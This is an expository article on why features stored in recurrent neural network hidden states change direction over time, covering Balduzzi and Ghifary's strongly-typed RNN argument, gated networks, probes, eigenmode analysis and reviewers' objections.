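# Why features in recurrent neural networks change meaning over time, and designs that keep them fixed

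## What does a recurrent network store, and what is a feature in it?

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence, such as speech or text, one item at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. Whatever the network retains from earlier items is stored in the hidden state. Researchers who want to know what a network has retained look for features, which are patterns of numbers in the hidden state that represent a particular fact about the input. Balduzzi and Ghifary (2016), in *Strongly-Typed Recurrent Neural Networks*, argued that the standard designs rotate these patterns from one time step to the next, which would leave a feature without a fixed meaning. Judging that argument requires a fairly exact definition of a feature and some linear algebra.

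### One step of the network

The simplest design, the "vanilla" recurrent network, has one update rule:

$$h_t = \sigma(V h_{t-1} + W x_t + b)$$

Suppose the network reads "the dogs near the tree bark" and predicts each next word. At step 2, the vector $x_2$ represents the word "dogs", and the old state $h_1$ holds what remains of "the". The matrix $W$ turns $x_2$ into $d$ numbers, where $d$ is the length of the hidden state. The recurrent matrix $V$, a $d$ by $d$ table of learned numbers, turns $h_1$ into $d$ more, each a weighted sum of all the old coordinates. The network adds these two vectors and a constant offset $b$, then applies the squashing function $\sigma$ to each coordinate separately. The result, $h_2$, is the network's record of "the dogs". Another matrix turns $h_2$ into a score for every word in the vocabulary, and these scores are converted into probabilities for the next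 word. Training sets the matrices once, and the network then applies the same ones at every step.

After "tree", the network should favour "bark" over "barks" because the subject is plural. That subject arrived three steps earlier, and a singular noun has arrived since. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *RNNs and LSTMs*, give a harder case, "The flights the airline was canceling were full", where the singular "airline" is closer to "were" than the plural subject "flights" is. They also point out that the hidden state must both supply the current prediction and carry forward what later predictions will need.

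The lag of a piece of information is the number of steps since the network wrote it into the hidden state. When the verb is due, "dogs" has lag 3. To see what has happened to it by then, write the recurrence out over time, which is what "unrolling" means. Leave out $\sigma$ and $b$ for the moment, start from a state of zeros, and let $z_s = W x_s$ be the contribution of word $s$. Then

$$h_5 = z_5 + V z_4 + V^2 z_3 + V^3 z_2 + V^4 z_1$$

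The state contains "dogs" as $V^3 z_2$, its original contribution after three multiplications by the recurrent matrix.

Restoring $\sigma$ makes the sum inexact, but it is often still a useful approximation. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) studies networks that judge whether a review is positive or negative. It approximates each network near its fixed points, which are states that barely change when no input arrives. In this approximation, a word's effect $k$ steps later is its initial effect multiplied by the $k$-th power of a single Jacobian, the matrix of the update's local slopes. The approximation tracked the full network with small errors. Powers of a matrix are therefore a reasonable first model of how a memory changes over time, at least for networks that stay near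 such points.

### Gated networks

Vanilla networks lose stored values quickly. If each step multiplies a value by 0.9, about 4% of it is left after 30 steps. The two classic remedies are the long short-term memory network (LSTM) of 1997 and the gated recurrent unit (GRU) of 2014. Both use gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of a stored value the network keeps, writes or outputs. The equations below follow *Gated Recurrent Networks*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, with the letters changed to match the ones above. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate.

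An LSTM carries two vectors, a memory cell $c_t$ and an exposed state $h_t$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
i_t &= \sigma(V_i h_{t-1} + W_i x_t + b_i)\\
f_t &= \sigma(V_f h_{t-1} + W_f x_t + b_f)\\
o_t &= \sigma(V_o h_{t-1} + W_o x_t + b_o)\\
\tilde{c}_t &= \tanh(V_c h_{t-1} + W_c x_t + b_c)\\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $f_t$ is the fraction of the cell to keep, $i_t$ the fraction of the new candidate $\tilde{c}_t$ to write, and $o_t$ the fraction to output. In the textbook's example, a cell coordinate holds 0.8. With $f_t = 0.95$, $i_t = 0.1$ and $\tilde{c}_t = -0.5$, it moves to 0.71. With $o_t = 0.2$, the rest of the network receives only $0.2 \tanh(0.71) \approx 0.12$.

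The fifth line contains no matrix, so coordinate 17 of the old cell, for example, passes directly only into coordinate 17 of the new cell. But each of the first four lines multiplies the whole of $h_{t-1}$ by a matrix, so content can still move from one cell coordinate to another by leaving through the output gate, passing through $V_c$ or one of the gate matrices, and re-entering the cell. Balduzzi and Ghifary use a slightly simpler LSTM, with $1 - f_t$ in place of the separate write gate and $\tanh$ on the output gate, but the division between matrix and coordinatewise parts is the same.

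The GRU has only one state vector:

$$
\begin{aligned}
r_t &= \sigma(V_r h_{t-1} + W_r x_t + b_r)\\
f_t &= \sigma(V_f h_{t-1} + W_f x_t + b_f)\\
\tilde{h}_t &= \tanh(V_h (r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + W_h x_t + b_h)\\
h_t &= f_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1 - f_t) \odot \tilde{h}_t
\end{aligned}
$$

The last line again keeps or replaces each coordinate separately. But the candidate $\tilde{h}_t$ depends on the old state through the matrix $V_h$, and the reset gate $r_t$ controls which coordinates contribute. Old content stays in its coordinate when $f_t$ is near 1, but any that survives when $f_t$ is near 0 has passed through $V_h$.

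### What a matrix does to a direction

The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For (2, 1) and (3, −1), it is 6 − 1 = 5. It is zero when the vectors are orthogonal (at right angles). If one of the vectors has length 1, the dot product measures how far the other extends along it.

A basis is a set of axes for describing vectors. Changing the basis changes a vector's coordinates but not the vector itself, just as a street corner has different coordinates on a north-south grid and on a grid that follows the avenues. If the axes have length 1 and are at right angles, each new coordinate is the dot product of the vector with the corresponding new axis. A rotation moves the vector and leaves the axes alone. In both cases, you multiply the coordinates by an orthogonal matrix, which is a matrix that preserves all lengths and angles, such as a rotation or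 a mirror image. You therefore can't tell from the coordinates alone whether the vector or the axes turned.

Most matrices stretch as well as turn. The singular value decomposition, $V = P D Q^{\mathsf{T}}$, separates the two effects. *We Recommend a Singular Value Decomposition* (Austin, 2009) describes it as the search for a grid of perpendicular lines that the matrix sends to another grid of perpendicular lines. The columns of $Q$ are the axes of the input grid, those of $P$ are the axes of the output grid, and the diagonal matrix $D$ holds the stretch along each axis. One example in the article is a shear, which slides the plane sideways like a pushed deck of cards. If the input grid is turned by about 58 degrees, the output grid is perpendicular too, and the stretches are the golden ratio and its reciprocal. Every matrix has such a pair of grids, but the two usually differ. The output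 axes of one multiplication are then not the input axes of the next, so the stretches alone don't determine the effect of twenty multiplications.

Eigenvectors are useful for describing repeated multiplication by a matrix. An eigenvector is a vector that the matrix only multiplies by a number $\lambda$, its eigenvalue, so $k$ multiplications scale it by $\lambda^k$. A symmetric matrix, which is unchanged when reflected across its diagonal, has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors and only scales or flips vectors along those directions. A rotation of the plane by 30 degrees leaves no direction in place, and its eigenvalues are complex numbers. The textbook section *Complex Eigenvalues* shows that a conjugate pair of complex eigenvalues corresponds to a plane in which the matrix turns vectors around an ellipse while scaling them by $|\lambda|$. Under repeated multiplication, a vector in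 that plane spirals inwards if $|\lambda|$ is below 1, keeps going around the ellipse if it equals 1, and spirals outwards if it is above 1. For a typical large matrix, the space splits into lines along which the matrix scales vectors and planes in which it turns them.

### Units, write directions and read directions

A unit is a single coordinate of the hidden state. In early attempts to interpret recurrent networks, researchers plotted units one at a time and looked for ones that responded to something recognisable. Only a few did. When Maheswaranathan and colleagues plotted every unit of an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, the traces looked inscrutable. Yet two or three directions in the state space accounted for about 90% of the variation in the network's activity over 1,000 reviews. Words such as "amazing" pushed the state one way in this low-dimensional space and words such as "horrible"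 pushed it the opposite way, so sentiment was easy to read there, though not from any single unit.

Here, a feature is a direction in the hidden state that carries a particular piece of information, and a unit is the special case where that direction runs along one axis. This is the usual working definition, but it is an assumption. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish the strong claim that networks represent all their features as directions from the weak claim that they represent only some that way. The strong claim has counterexamples, including a recurrent network (a GRU) that stores a token's position in concentric layers, like an onion. In such a case, it is unclear which way a feature points.

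Even when a feature is a direction, there are two directions to keep apart. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish the vector along which a network writes a feature from the vector along which a reader recovers it. Call them $a$ and $m$. If the state is a sum of features with strengths $\alpha_j$, each along its own write direction $a_j$, then reading along $m_i$ gives

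$$\sum_j \alpha_j \,(m_i \cdot a_j)$$

The $j = i$ term is the signal, and the other terms are interference. Suppose a network with two units writes grammatical number $n$ (+1 for plural, −1 for singular) along (1, 0) and tense $\tau$ along (1, 1). The state is then $(n + \tau, \tau)$. Reading along number's write direction, (1, 0), gives $n + \tau$, which mixes number and tense, while reading along (1, −1) gives $n$, because (1, −1) is orthogonal to the direction that carries tense. The best direction for reading a feature therefore depends on what else is in the state.

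### Probes

Nobody knows the read directions in advance, so researchers fit them from data. A probe, or diagnostic classifier, is a simple classifier trained to predict some fact from the hidden state. In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) used probes to study networks that evaluate nested arithmetic expressions. They proposed ways a network might compute the answer, worked out what the hidden state should contain at every step in each case, and trained probes to check whether it did.

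In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) applied probes to grammatical number. They ran an LSTM language model with two layers of 650 units over 1,000 sentences that had five words between subject and verb, labelled the resulting state vectors "singular" or "plural", and trained classifiers to predict the label. Accuracy well above chance on unseen sentences is evidence that the state contains the information, but not that the network's predictions depend on it. To test that, they also used the probes to alter the states and checked whether the model's choice of verb changed.

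If the probe is linear, its weights are a read direction $m$, and its output is a dot product that it compares with a threshold. A poor result can mean that the information isn't stored linearly, or that the probe was trained on a different label from the one the network represents. Lee and colleagues describe an example of the second case in OthelloGPT, a language model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move reached 99%. The network stored the information linearly, but under a label that swaps colours with every turn.

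### When a feature keeps its meaning

A feature keeps its meaning over time if one fixed read direction recovers the same information at every lag. In the linear model, a feature written along $a$ lies along $V^k a$ after $k$ steps. It therefore keeps its meaning if there is a single read direction $m$ for which $m \cdot V^k a$ stays roughly constant as $k$ grows, and $m$ responds little to the rest of the state.

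Fading violates this condition only mildly. If $V$ shrinks $a$ by a tenth at each step, the sign of the reading still separates plural from singular until the signal becomes too small to distinguish from other content. Fading does more harm to a graded quantity such as sentiment, because a strong word from long ago and a weak recent one can give the same reading. An eigenvalue of −0.9 is worse still, because the reading changes sign at every step and a plural subject looks singular at every odd lag. If $V$ rotates the relevant plane by 30 degrees a step, a readout along the original direction recovers 87% of the signal at lag 1, half at lag 2, and none at lag 3, when "bark" is due. No other fixed direction in that plane works at every lag.

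Giulianelli and colleagues tested whether a network represents grammatical number uniformly over time by training a separate probe on the states from each time step and trying every probe on every other step. If the representation is uniform, a probe fitted at the subject should also work several words later. If that probe fails where a freshly fitted one succeeds, the information is still there but the old direction no longer recovers it. The failure may come from interference by newer words rather than a change in the feature's own direction. A single compromise direction might also have worked at every step, even though none of the separately fitted probes found it. Fitting one probe to the states from all steps together checks for such a direction.

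A feature with a fixed direction is easier to read and edit. A single dot product per step shows whether the network currently stores a plural subject, however long ago that subject appeared. If the direction changes over time, the reader needs a different direction for each lag (the number of steps since the feature was written) and must also know the lag, which the state does not record. Old and new content also share the same vector, so an old feature that has rotated far enough can be mistaken for a new feature of another kind. Editing what the network has stored is harder too, because the vector to add depends on when the network wrote the original. Balduzzi and Ghifary compare the situation to adding joules to volts. They grant that networks with this defect can perform outstandingly, but object that such networks are hard to reason about.

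## Why does a feature change direction when the recurrence is unrolled?

The expansion of $h_5$, in which "dogs" appears as $V^3 z_2$, is one case of a general formula. Under the same simplifications, $h_1 = W x_1$ and $h_2 = V W x_1 + W x_2$. Each later step multiplies everything already in the sum by $V$ once more and adds one new term, so

$$h_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t} V^{t-s}\, W x_s$$

The exponent $t-s$ is the lag. A word that arrived $k$ steps ago contributes $V^k W x$, so the weights that connect it to a given unit depend on its age. Unit 1 responds to a new word through the first row of $W$, to the previous word through the first row of $VW$, and to the one before that through the first row of $V^2W$. But the matrix that scores the next word applies the same weights to unit 1 regardless of the age of its content.

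*Short-Term Memory in Orthogonal Neural Networks* (White, Lee and Sompolinsky) analyses how much of its past input such a linear network can recover. One number enters at each step along a fixed vector $v$, so the number from $k$ steps ago lies along $V^k v$, where $V$ is the recurrent matrix. The paper fits a separate readout vector for each lag and scores it from 0 (no recall) to 1 (perfect recall). Without noise, the scores over all lags add up to the number of units for any stable $V$, so a change of direction doesn't have to destroy information. But when $V$ is a rotation with slight shrinkage, the directions for different lags overlap, and old inputs can interfere with new ones.

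### A quarter turn in two dimensions

Take a state with two units and the recurrent matrix

$$V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

which turns every vector anticlockwise by 90 degrees. Suppose the network writes "plural" along the first axis, as (1, 0), and nothing else arrives.

| Lag | Stored vector | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | +1 | 0 |
| 1 | (0, 1) | 0 | +1 |
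| 2 | (−1, 0) | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, −1) | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | (1, 0) | +1 | 0 |

The value of unit 1 goes +1, 0, −1, 0, +1 while the stored fact stays the same. If the network encodes "singular" as (−1, 0), a plural noun from two steps ago looks identical to a current singular noun. If the second axis represents tense, a plural noun from one step ago looks like a new tense marker.

The damage is worse when the network writes the same fact twice. In "cats and dogs", suppose that "and" writes nothing. After the network reads "dogs", that word contributes (1, 0) and "cats", at lag 2, contributes (−1, 0). The sum is (0, 0), so the state after two plural nouns is the same as the state after none. Even with no turn, a plural and a singular would cancel, but the turn makes a fact cancel with a repetition of itself. Over a longer text, unit 1 holds $n_t - n_{t-2} + n_{t-4} - \dots$, where $n_t$ is the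 grammatical number of word $t$, and this sum seems to have no use in choosing a verb.

A quarter turn is a fairly realistic example. *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences* (Orvieto, Smith and colleagues, 2023) uses a clockwise quarter turn to illustrate a matrix with complex eigenvalues. It also cites a classical theorem about matrices with independent random entries, a common starting point for training. As such a matrix grows, with the usual scaling of its entries, its eigenvalues spread evenly over the disc of radius 1 in the complex plane. Almost all of them are then complex, with evenly spread angles, so half of the corresponding planes turn by more than 90 degrees per step. The content in most of these planes fades quickly, since only 19% of the eigenvalues have a magnitude above 0.9. Training could in principle remove the turning, but *Real-Time Recurrent Learning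 using Trace Units in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a small experiment in which complex eigenvalues arose during the training of both linear and nonlinear networks with full recurrent matrices.

### Scaling and shearing

A symmetric $V$ behaves much better. Take

$$V = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

The symmetric matrix with rows (0.6, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.6) multiplies vectors along (1, 1) by 0.9 and vectors along (1, −1) by 0.3. If the feature "plural" is stored along (1, 1), it shrinks by a tenth at each step and keeps its direction. If it is stored along the first axis, it moves from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.3), (0.45, 0.36) and (0.378, 0.351), because its (1, −1) component shrinks faster than its (1, 1) component. A symmetric matrix can therefore change a stored vector's direction, but here the vector approaches the (1, 1) line instead of rotating indefinitely.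 Unit 1 never changes sign, and the components along (1, 1) and (1, −1) only shrink.

A shear causes trouble of another kind. The matrix

$$V = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

leaves (1, 0) where it is and sends (0, 1) to (1, 1), then (2, 1), then (3, 1). If the network writes number $n$ along the first axis and tense $\tau$ along the second, unit 1 holds $n + k\tau$ after $k$ steps. Number has stayed on its own axis throughout, and nothing has gone round in a circle. Yet no fixed read direction recovers number cleanly at every lag, since the amount of tense to subtract grows with $k$.

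Large recurrent matrices usually combine rotation, scaling and shear. In *Non-normal Recurrent Neural Network (nnRNN)*, Kerg, Goyette and colleagues (2019) build a recurrent matrix $V$ with separate parts for these effects. In a suitable set of perpendicular axes, $V$ is a series of 2 by 2 blocks plus a triangular part. Each block rotates a plane by an angle $\theta_i$ and scales it by $\gamma_i$. The triangular part passes content only from earlier axes to later ones, as a shear does with two axes. Training adjusts both parts. The networks learned a nearly pure rotation on tasks that mainly require memory, but also developed the triangular part on tasks that require continued computation on the input. *Strongly-Typed Recurrent Neural Networks* describes classical features as "rotated across time steps", and "rotation" in this debate is best taken as shorthand for any such mixing between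 directions, including shears.

### What the squashing function changes

With $\sigma$ restored, the state is a nest of functions, $\sigma(V\sigma(V\sigma(\cdots) + W x_{t-1} + b) + W x_t + b)$, and the contributions of different words no longer simply add. One can still ask how a small change to an old state alters the present one. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, express the answer as a product with one factor per step. For the update rule used here it is

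$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_s} = D_t V\, D_{t-1} V \cdots D_{s+1} V$$

where $D_i$ is a diagonal matrix that holds the slope of $\sigma$ for each unit at step $i$. For tanh the slopes are at most 1, and for the logistic function at most 1/4, so squashing tends to make old content fade faster.

The tanh also changes the angle through which a feature's direction turns at each step. Suppose $V$ turns the plane by 45 degrees, so that a small change along (1, 0) becomes (0.71, 0.71). If the current word has pushed unit 2 up to 0.95, where the slope of tanh is about 0.1, and left unit 1 near zero, where the slope is about 1, the change comes out as (0.71, 0.07), a turn of 6 degrees instead of 45. A different word would have produced a different angle. The direction of an old feature therefore depends on the words in between as well as on its lag, whereas in the linear network it depends only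 on the lag. Even a reader who knows the lag can't work out the direction without running the nonlinear network.

The nonlinearity $\sigma$ bends a feature's direction because it acts on each unit separately. *Echo State Networks with Self-Normalizing Activations on the Hyper-Sphere* studies a network whose nonlinearity instead divides the whole state by its length. An old input still passes through $V^{t-s}$ and is then only divided by a number that depends on the inputs, so its direction is exactly the same as in the linear network. Ordinary networks come close to this behavior only where the slopes of $\sigma$ hardly vary from step to step, as in the sentiment networks of Maheswaranathan and colleagues near their fixed points. Balduzzi and Ghifary leave $\sigma$ out of their argument because the flaw they describe arises even without it.

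### The argument from dot products

Balduzzi and Ghifary treat a unit as a measuring device. When a layer computes $Wx$, each unit takes the dot product of $x$ with one row of $W$. This measures how closely the input resembles the pattern in that row, so up to this point the unit has a clear meaning.

Now apply $V$ twice. Write $v_i$ for row $i$ of $V$ and $c_j$ for column $j$. Coordinate $i$ of the result is

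$$(V^2 z)_i = \sum_j (v_i \cdot c_j)\, z_j$$

Comparing row $i$ of the matrix with every column of the same matrix gives the pattern that unit $i$ matches at lag 2, which is then compared with $z$. This pattern generally looks little like $v_i$, the pattern unit $i$ matches at lag 1. In the quarter-turn network, unit 1 compares new content with (1, 0), content at lag 1 with (0, −1), and content at lag 2 with (−1, 0), then outputs the total. Balduzzi and Ghifary call such features tangled and uninterpretable.

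### The argument from types

Their second version borrows a rule from physics, that only quantities in the same units can be added. To apply it to vectors they need a counterpart of a unit of measurement, which they call a type. A type is a $d$-dimensional vector space with an inner product (a rule for taking dot products) and a chosen basis $t_1, \dots, t_d$ such that

$$\langle t_i, t_j \rangle = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } i = j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

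The coordinates of a vector $v$ in that type are the numbers $v_i = \langle v, t_i \rangle$. The same space with a different set of axes is a different type. Four kinds of operation are admissible:

| Operation | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unary | Apply one function to each coordinate; the type stays the same | tanh of an LSTM's memory cell |
| Binary | Combine two vectors of the same type coordinate by coordinate, by addition, subtraction, maximum, minimum or selection of one of the two | Adding the kept and the newly written parts of the cell |
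| Type transformation | Send each axis of one type to the matching axis of another, with an orthogonal matrix | $P$ or $Q^{\mathsf{T}}$ in a singular value decomposition |
| Diagonalisation | Use the coordinates of one vector as multipliers for those of another, which keeps its type | A forget gate acting on the old cell |

The analogy with physics is loose, as they acknowledge. Squaring a length in metres gives square metres, but squaring every coordinate of a vector leaves its type unchanged.

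Multiplication by a general matrix isn't on the list, but the singular value decomposition $V = PDQ^{\mathsf{T}}$ breaks it into steps that are. $Q^{\mathsf{T}}$ moves the vector to a new type, $D$ scales its coordinates there, and $P$ moves it to another type. A feedforward network, which passes its input through a series of layers once, can chain such steps without breaking a rule, because it never adds the output of one layer to the output of the next. A recurrent network does add them. Two applications of $V$ give

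$$V^2 = P D\,(Q^{\mathsf{T}} P)\,D Q^{\mathsf{T}}$$

and by the paper's accounting, $Vz$ ends up in the second of a series of new types and $V^2z$ in the fourth. The unrolled sum adds the two, along with terms in $V^3$, $V^4$ and so on. That is a binary operation on vectors of different types, which the rules forbid, and it is where the comparison with adding joules to volts comes from.

The factor in the middle, $Q^{\mathsf{T}}P$, measures the mismatch between the output axes and input axes of $V$. For a symmetric matrix the two sets of axes coincide, the factor drops out, and $V^k = P D^k P^{\mathsf{T}}$ scales along the same axes every time. Balduzzi and Ghifary mention this as a possible remedy but pursue another. For the shear, the input axes are at about 58 degrees and the output axes at about 32, which gives a turn of roughly 27 degrees between one scaling and the next. The type argument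 therefore counts against the shear as well as the quarter turn, although the shear has no complex eigenvalues. A critic can reply that all these vectors lie in one space, where addition is always defined.

### LSTMs and GRUs

The paper extends this criticism to LSTMs and GRUs in a single sentence, without a derivation. It later calls both designs "weakly typed" because the LSTM's cell update and the GRU's reset gate limit the mixing.

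A rough calculation gives an idea of how much mixing is left in an LSTM. Hold the gates constant, with the same values for every coordinate, and drop the squashing functions. The direct route through the forget gate $f$ and the detour through $o$, $V_c$ and $i$ then add up to

$$c_t = (f I + i\,o\,V_c)\, c_{t-1} + \text{new input}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. With the gate values from the textbook example, $f = 0.95$, $i = 0.1$ and $o = 0.2$, the matrix in brackets is $0.95\,I + 0.02\,V_c$. If $V_c$ is a quarter turn, the cell turns by only 1.2 degrees per step, or 36 degrees over 30 steps. With all three gates at 0.5 it turns by about 27 degrees in a single step. So the charge is correct for LSTMs, but its weight depends on the gates, and an LSTM that holds on to its memory with nearly closed write and output gates can keep a feature almost still.

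### Dropout and batch normalisation

As empirical support, Balduzzi and Ghifary cite two training techniques that seemed to work only on vertical connections, which run from the input to a layer or from one layer to the next. The techniques seemed to fail on horizontal connections, which link a state to its successor. They take this as a sign that the horizontal connections are themselves problematic.

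One of the techniques is dropout, which sets randomly chosen units to zero during training so that the network doesn't come to depend on any of them. In *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization*, Zaremba, Sutskever and Vinyals (2014) applied it only to the vertical connections of LSTMs that predicted the next word in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of news text. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 114.5 for their best network without dropout to 78.4 for a much larger one with it. Their tables include no network with horizontal dropout, so they don't show how badly one would have done. They avoided horizontal dropout because it disturbs stored information again at every step, whereas vertical dropout disturbs it a fixed number of times, once per layer plus one. If training zeroed a random half of the stored values at each step, a given value would have a 1 in 1,024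 chance of lasting ten steps. This problem doesn't depend on mixed features, and would hurt a network with perfectly stationary features just as much.

If repeated noise is the cause, choosing the dropped units once per sequence should fix the problem. *A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) did this for all connections, including the horizontal ones, and reached a perplexity of 73.4 on the same data, although it also changed how dropout acted on the vertical connections. A few months later, *Recurrent Dropout without Memory Loss* (2016) reported gains on all its tasks from a form of horizontal dropout designed to preserve long-term memory.

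The other technique, batch normalisation, rescales each unit so that its values have a set mean and variance over a batch of training examples. Balduzzi and Ghifary write that it "fails completely" on horizontal connections, citing *Batch Normalized Recurrent Neural Networks* (Laurent, Pereyra and colleagues, 2015), but the results in that paper are milder. In 52 runs with simple recurrent networks that predicted text one character at a time, horizontal normalisation was slightly worse than none or at best equal, and the best validation losses were 1.11 with it and 1.10 without. At some high learning rates, only the normalised networks could train. Vertical normalisation was not a clear success either. In the largest LSTM, it cut training perplexity from 49.3 to 35.0 but raised validation perplexity from 81.8 to 97.4.

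Laurent and colleagues suspected that repeated rescaling made the training signal explode or vanish. A month after the strongly typed paper, *Recurrent Batch Normalization* (Cooijmans, Ballas and colleagues, March 2016) traced the problem to the scale's initial value. The usual setting gives each unit's input a variance of 1, which pushes tanh into its flat regions, where the training signal vanishes over many steps. Cooijmans and colleagues started with a scale of 0.1, kept separate statistics for each time step, and did not normalise the cell update. With horizontal normalisation, their LSTM improved from 90.2% to 95.4% accuracy at classifying images whose pixels arrived one at a time in scrambled order, and from 1.38 to 1.32 bits per character on the Penn Treebank, where lower is better. *Layer Normalization* (2016) proposed a related method that computes its statistics from the current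 time step alone. It normalises the sum of the horizontal and vertical inputs, and the paper reports much more stable dynamics from one hidden state to the next.

All of these repairs kept full recurrent matrices, which can still mix coordinates. This mixing is therefore unlikely to be why dropout and batch normalisation worked poorly before, so the case against classical recurrent networks rests on the algebra.

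## Is the change real, or only a matter of coordinates?

The International Conference on Machine Learning accepted *Strongly-Typed Recurrent Neural Networks* in 2016 and published three reviews of it, all favourable. One reviewer would have cut the theory to a paragraph, arguing that a model's properties and performance matter more than the ideas that inspired it. The other two doubted the type argument.

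### One output layer reads every state

One doubter asked how the results of $V$ and $V^2$ can differ in type when a single output layer reads every state. New inputs also enter the state in the same way at every step, so all the states seem to belong to one space.

The disagreement arises because coordinates alone don't show whether an orthogonal matrix has turned the vector or the axes. Balduzzi and Ghifary take it to turn the axes, so they assign $Vz$ and $V^2z$ to different types. But the output layer applies the same weights to the units at every step, and $W$ adds new words to them in the same way. The units are therefore the axes in use, and they stay fixed while the stored vector turns.

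That answers the literal charge, since the unrolled sum is ordinary addition within one space. But the feature's meaning still changes over time. Suppose the output layer in the quarter-turn network gives unit 1 a weight of +1 in the score for "bark". A plural noun that has just arrived raises the score, while one from two steps ago lowers it. An output layer that turned along with the content would avoid this, but a classical recurrent network uses the same output weights at every step.

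### Springs and masses

The other skeptical reviewer responded to the comparison with physics. The state of a system of springs and masses consists of positions and velocities, and the matrix that advances the state by a short time mixes the two. The spring constants, masses and times in that matrix have their own units, which cancel so that positions come out as positions again. The reviewer wrote, "So sometimes you can get back to the same type after all."

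In *Dimensional Analysis of Matrices*, Palanthandalam-Madapusi, Bernstein and Venugopal (2007) had already worked out the units of the update matrix for two masses joined by springs and dampers. The entry that turns coordinate $j$ into coordinate $i$ has the units of $i$ divided by the units of $j$. For example, an old velocity in metres per second is multiplied by an entry in seconds, which gives a contribution in metres to the new position. Multiplying the matrix by itself gives the same pattern of units, so its powers can be added.

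Balduzzi and Ghifary cite George Hart's 1995 book *Multidimensional Analysis* for the rule that only quantities with the same units can be added. In his web introduction to the book, Hart sorts square matrices with units into several classes. Some can't be squared, and others can be squared but have a square with different units from the original, so the two can't be added. In a third class, every power has the same units, so sums such as $Z^2 + Z$ are legitimate. The spring matrix belongs to this third class, and one can assign units to the entries of any recurrent matrix so that it does too.

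The singular value decomposition, which the type argument relies on, is harder to define when quantities have physical units. It requires lengths and right angles, and computing the length of a state with one position and one velocity would mean adding square metres to square metres per second squared. Hart lists the decomposition among the operations that are undefined for arbitrary arrays of quantities with units, and tries to repair it in the book's chapter *Norms, Adjoints, and Singular Value Decomposition*.

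A single mass on a spring shows the trouble. Choose the spring so that a quarter of a period turns position and velocity $(x, v)$ into $(v, -x)$, in metres and metres per second. This is a quarter turn, and its two stretches are 1 and 1. Now record the position in centimetres instead. The matrix becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 100 \\ -0.01 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and its stretches are 100 and 0.01, although the spring is the same. The eigenvalues are $i$ and $-i$ in both cases. The units of a neural network are plain numbers, so its singular value decomposition is perfectly well defined, but the physical analogy gives no reason to organise the argument around it.

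The same spring also shows what the reviewer's objection does not refute. If somebody pulls the mass one metre to the right and lets go, the state at quarter-period intervals is (1, 0), (0, −1), (−1, 0) and (0, 1). Each coordinate keeps its units throughout, and the first is always a position in metres. But the fact that somebody pulled the mass to the right moves between coordinates. It starts in the first, is in the second a quarter of a period later, and then returns to the first with the opposite sign. Balduzzi and Ghifary's complaint makes sense as a complaint about this movement, but the language of units obscures it.

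### Following a feature through its modes

Physicists don't find springs uninterpretable. They describe them by their modes, and the same description works for a recurrent network without $\sigma$. Suppose $V$ is diagonalisable, meaning that it has a full set of eigenvectors, complex ones included. Put the eigenvectors into the columns of a matrix $S$ and the eigenvalues on the diagonal of $\Lambda$. Then

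$$V = S \Lambda S^{-1}, \qquad V^k = S \Lambda^k S^{-1}$$

because each $S^{-1}S$ in the middle cancels. The lines and planes that $V$ maps to themselves are its eigenmodes. In a plane with eigenvalues $re^{\pm i\theta}$, in suitable coordinates, $k$ steps scale the content by $r^k$ and turn it by $k\theta$. Balduzzi and Ghifary work out $V^2z$ from the rows and columns of $V$ and call the result "a spaghetti-like mess". In eigenmode coordinates it takes one multiplication per mode.

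A reader who knows the lag can therefore undo the change. If $m$ is a good read direction for a feature at lag 0 and $V$ is invertible, the direction for lag $k$ is

$$m_k = (V^{-k})^{\mathsf{T}} m$$

since $m_k \cdot V^k a = m \cdot a$. Take a plane with $r = 0.9$ and $\theta = 30$ degrees. Three steps after "dogs", the signal is at 73% of its strength and at right angles to where it started, so the reader turns the read direction by 90 degrees and multiplies the result by 1.37. The separate readouts that White and colleagues fitted for each lag are readers of this kind, and *Episodic Memory Theory for the Mechanistic Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) applies powers of the recurrent matrix to a network's read directions to locate the items it has stored.

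Sometimes a reader can recover a feature without undoing the rotation. Suppose $V$ rotates three-dimensional space about its third axis, and the network writes "plural" along (1, 0, 1). The first two coordinates rotate, but the third stays at 1, so a reader who looks only at the third recovers the feature at every lag. A fixed direction is certain to fail only when the whole feature lies in modes that rotate or change sign. Nearly all modes of a large random matrix rotate, but a trained network may use just a few of its modes. In the sentiment networks of Maheswaranathan and colleagues, the slowest mode has an eigenvalue close to 1 and a time constant (the number of steps in which a value falls to 37%) of about 1,000 steps. The next two modes have time constants of about 100 steps. The rest fade sooner, so a reader interested in long memories can ignore nearly all of them.

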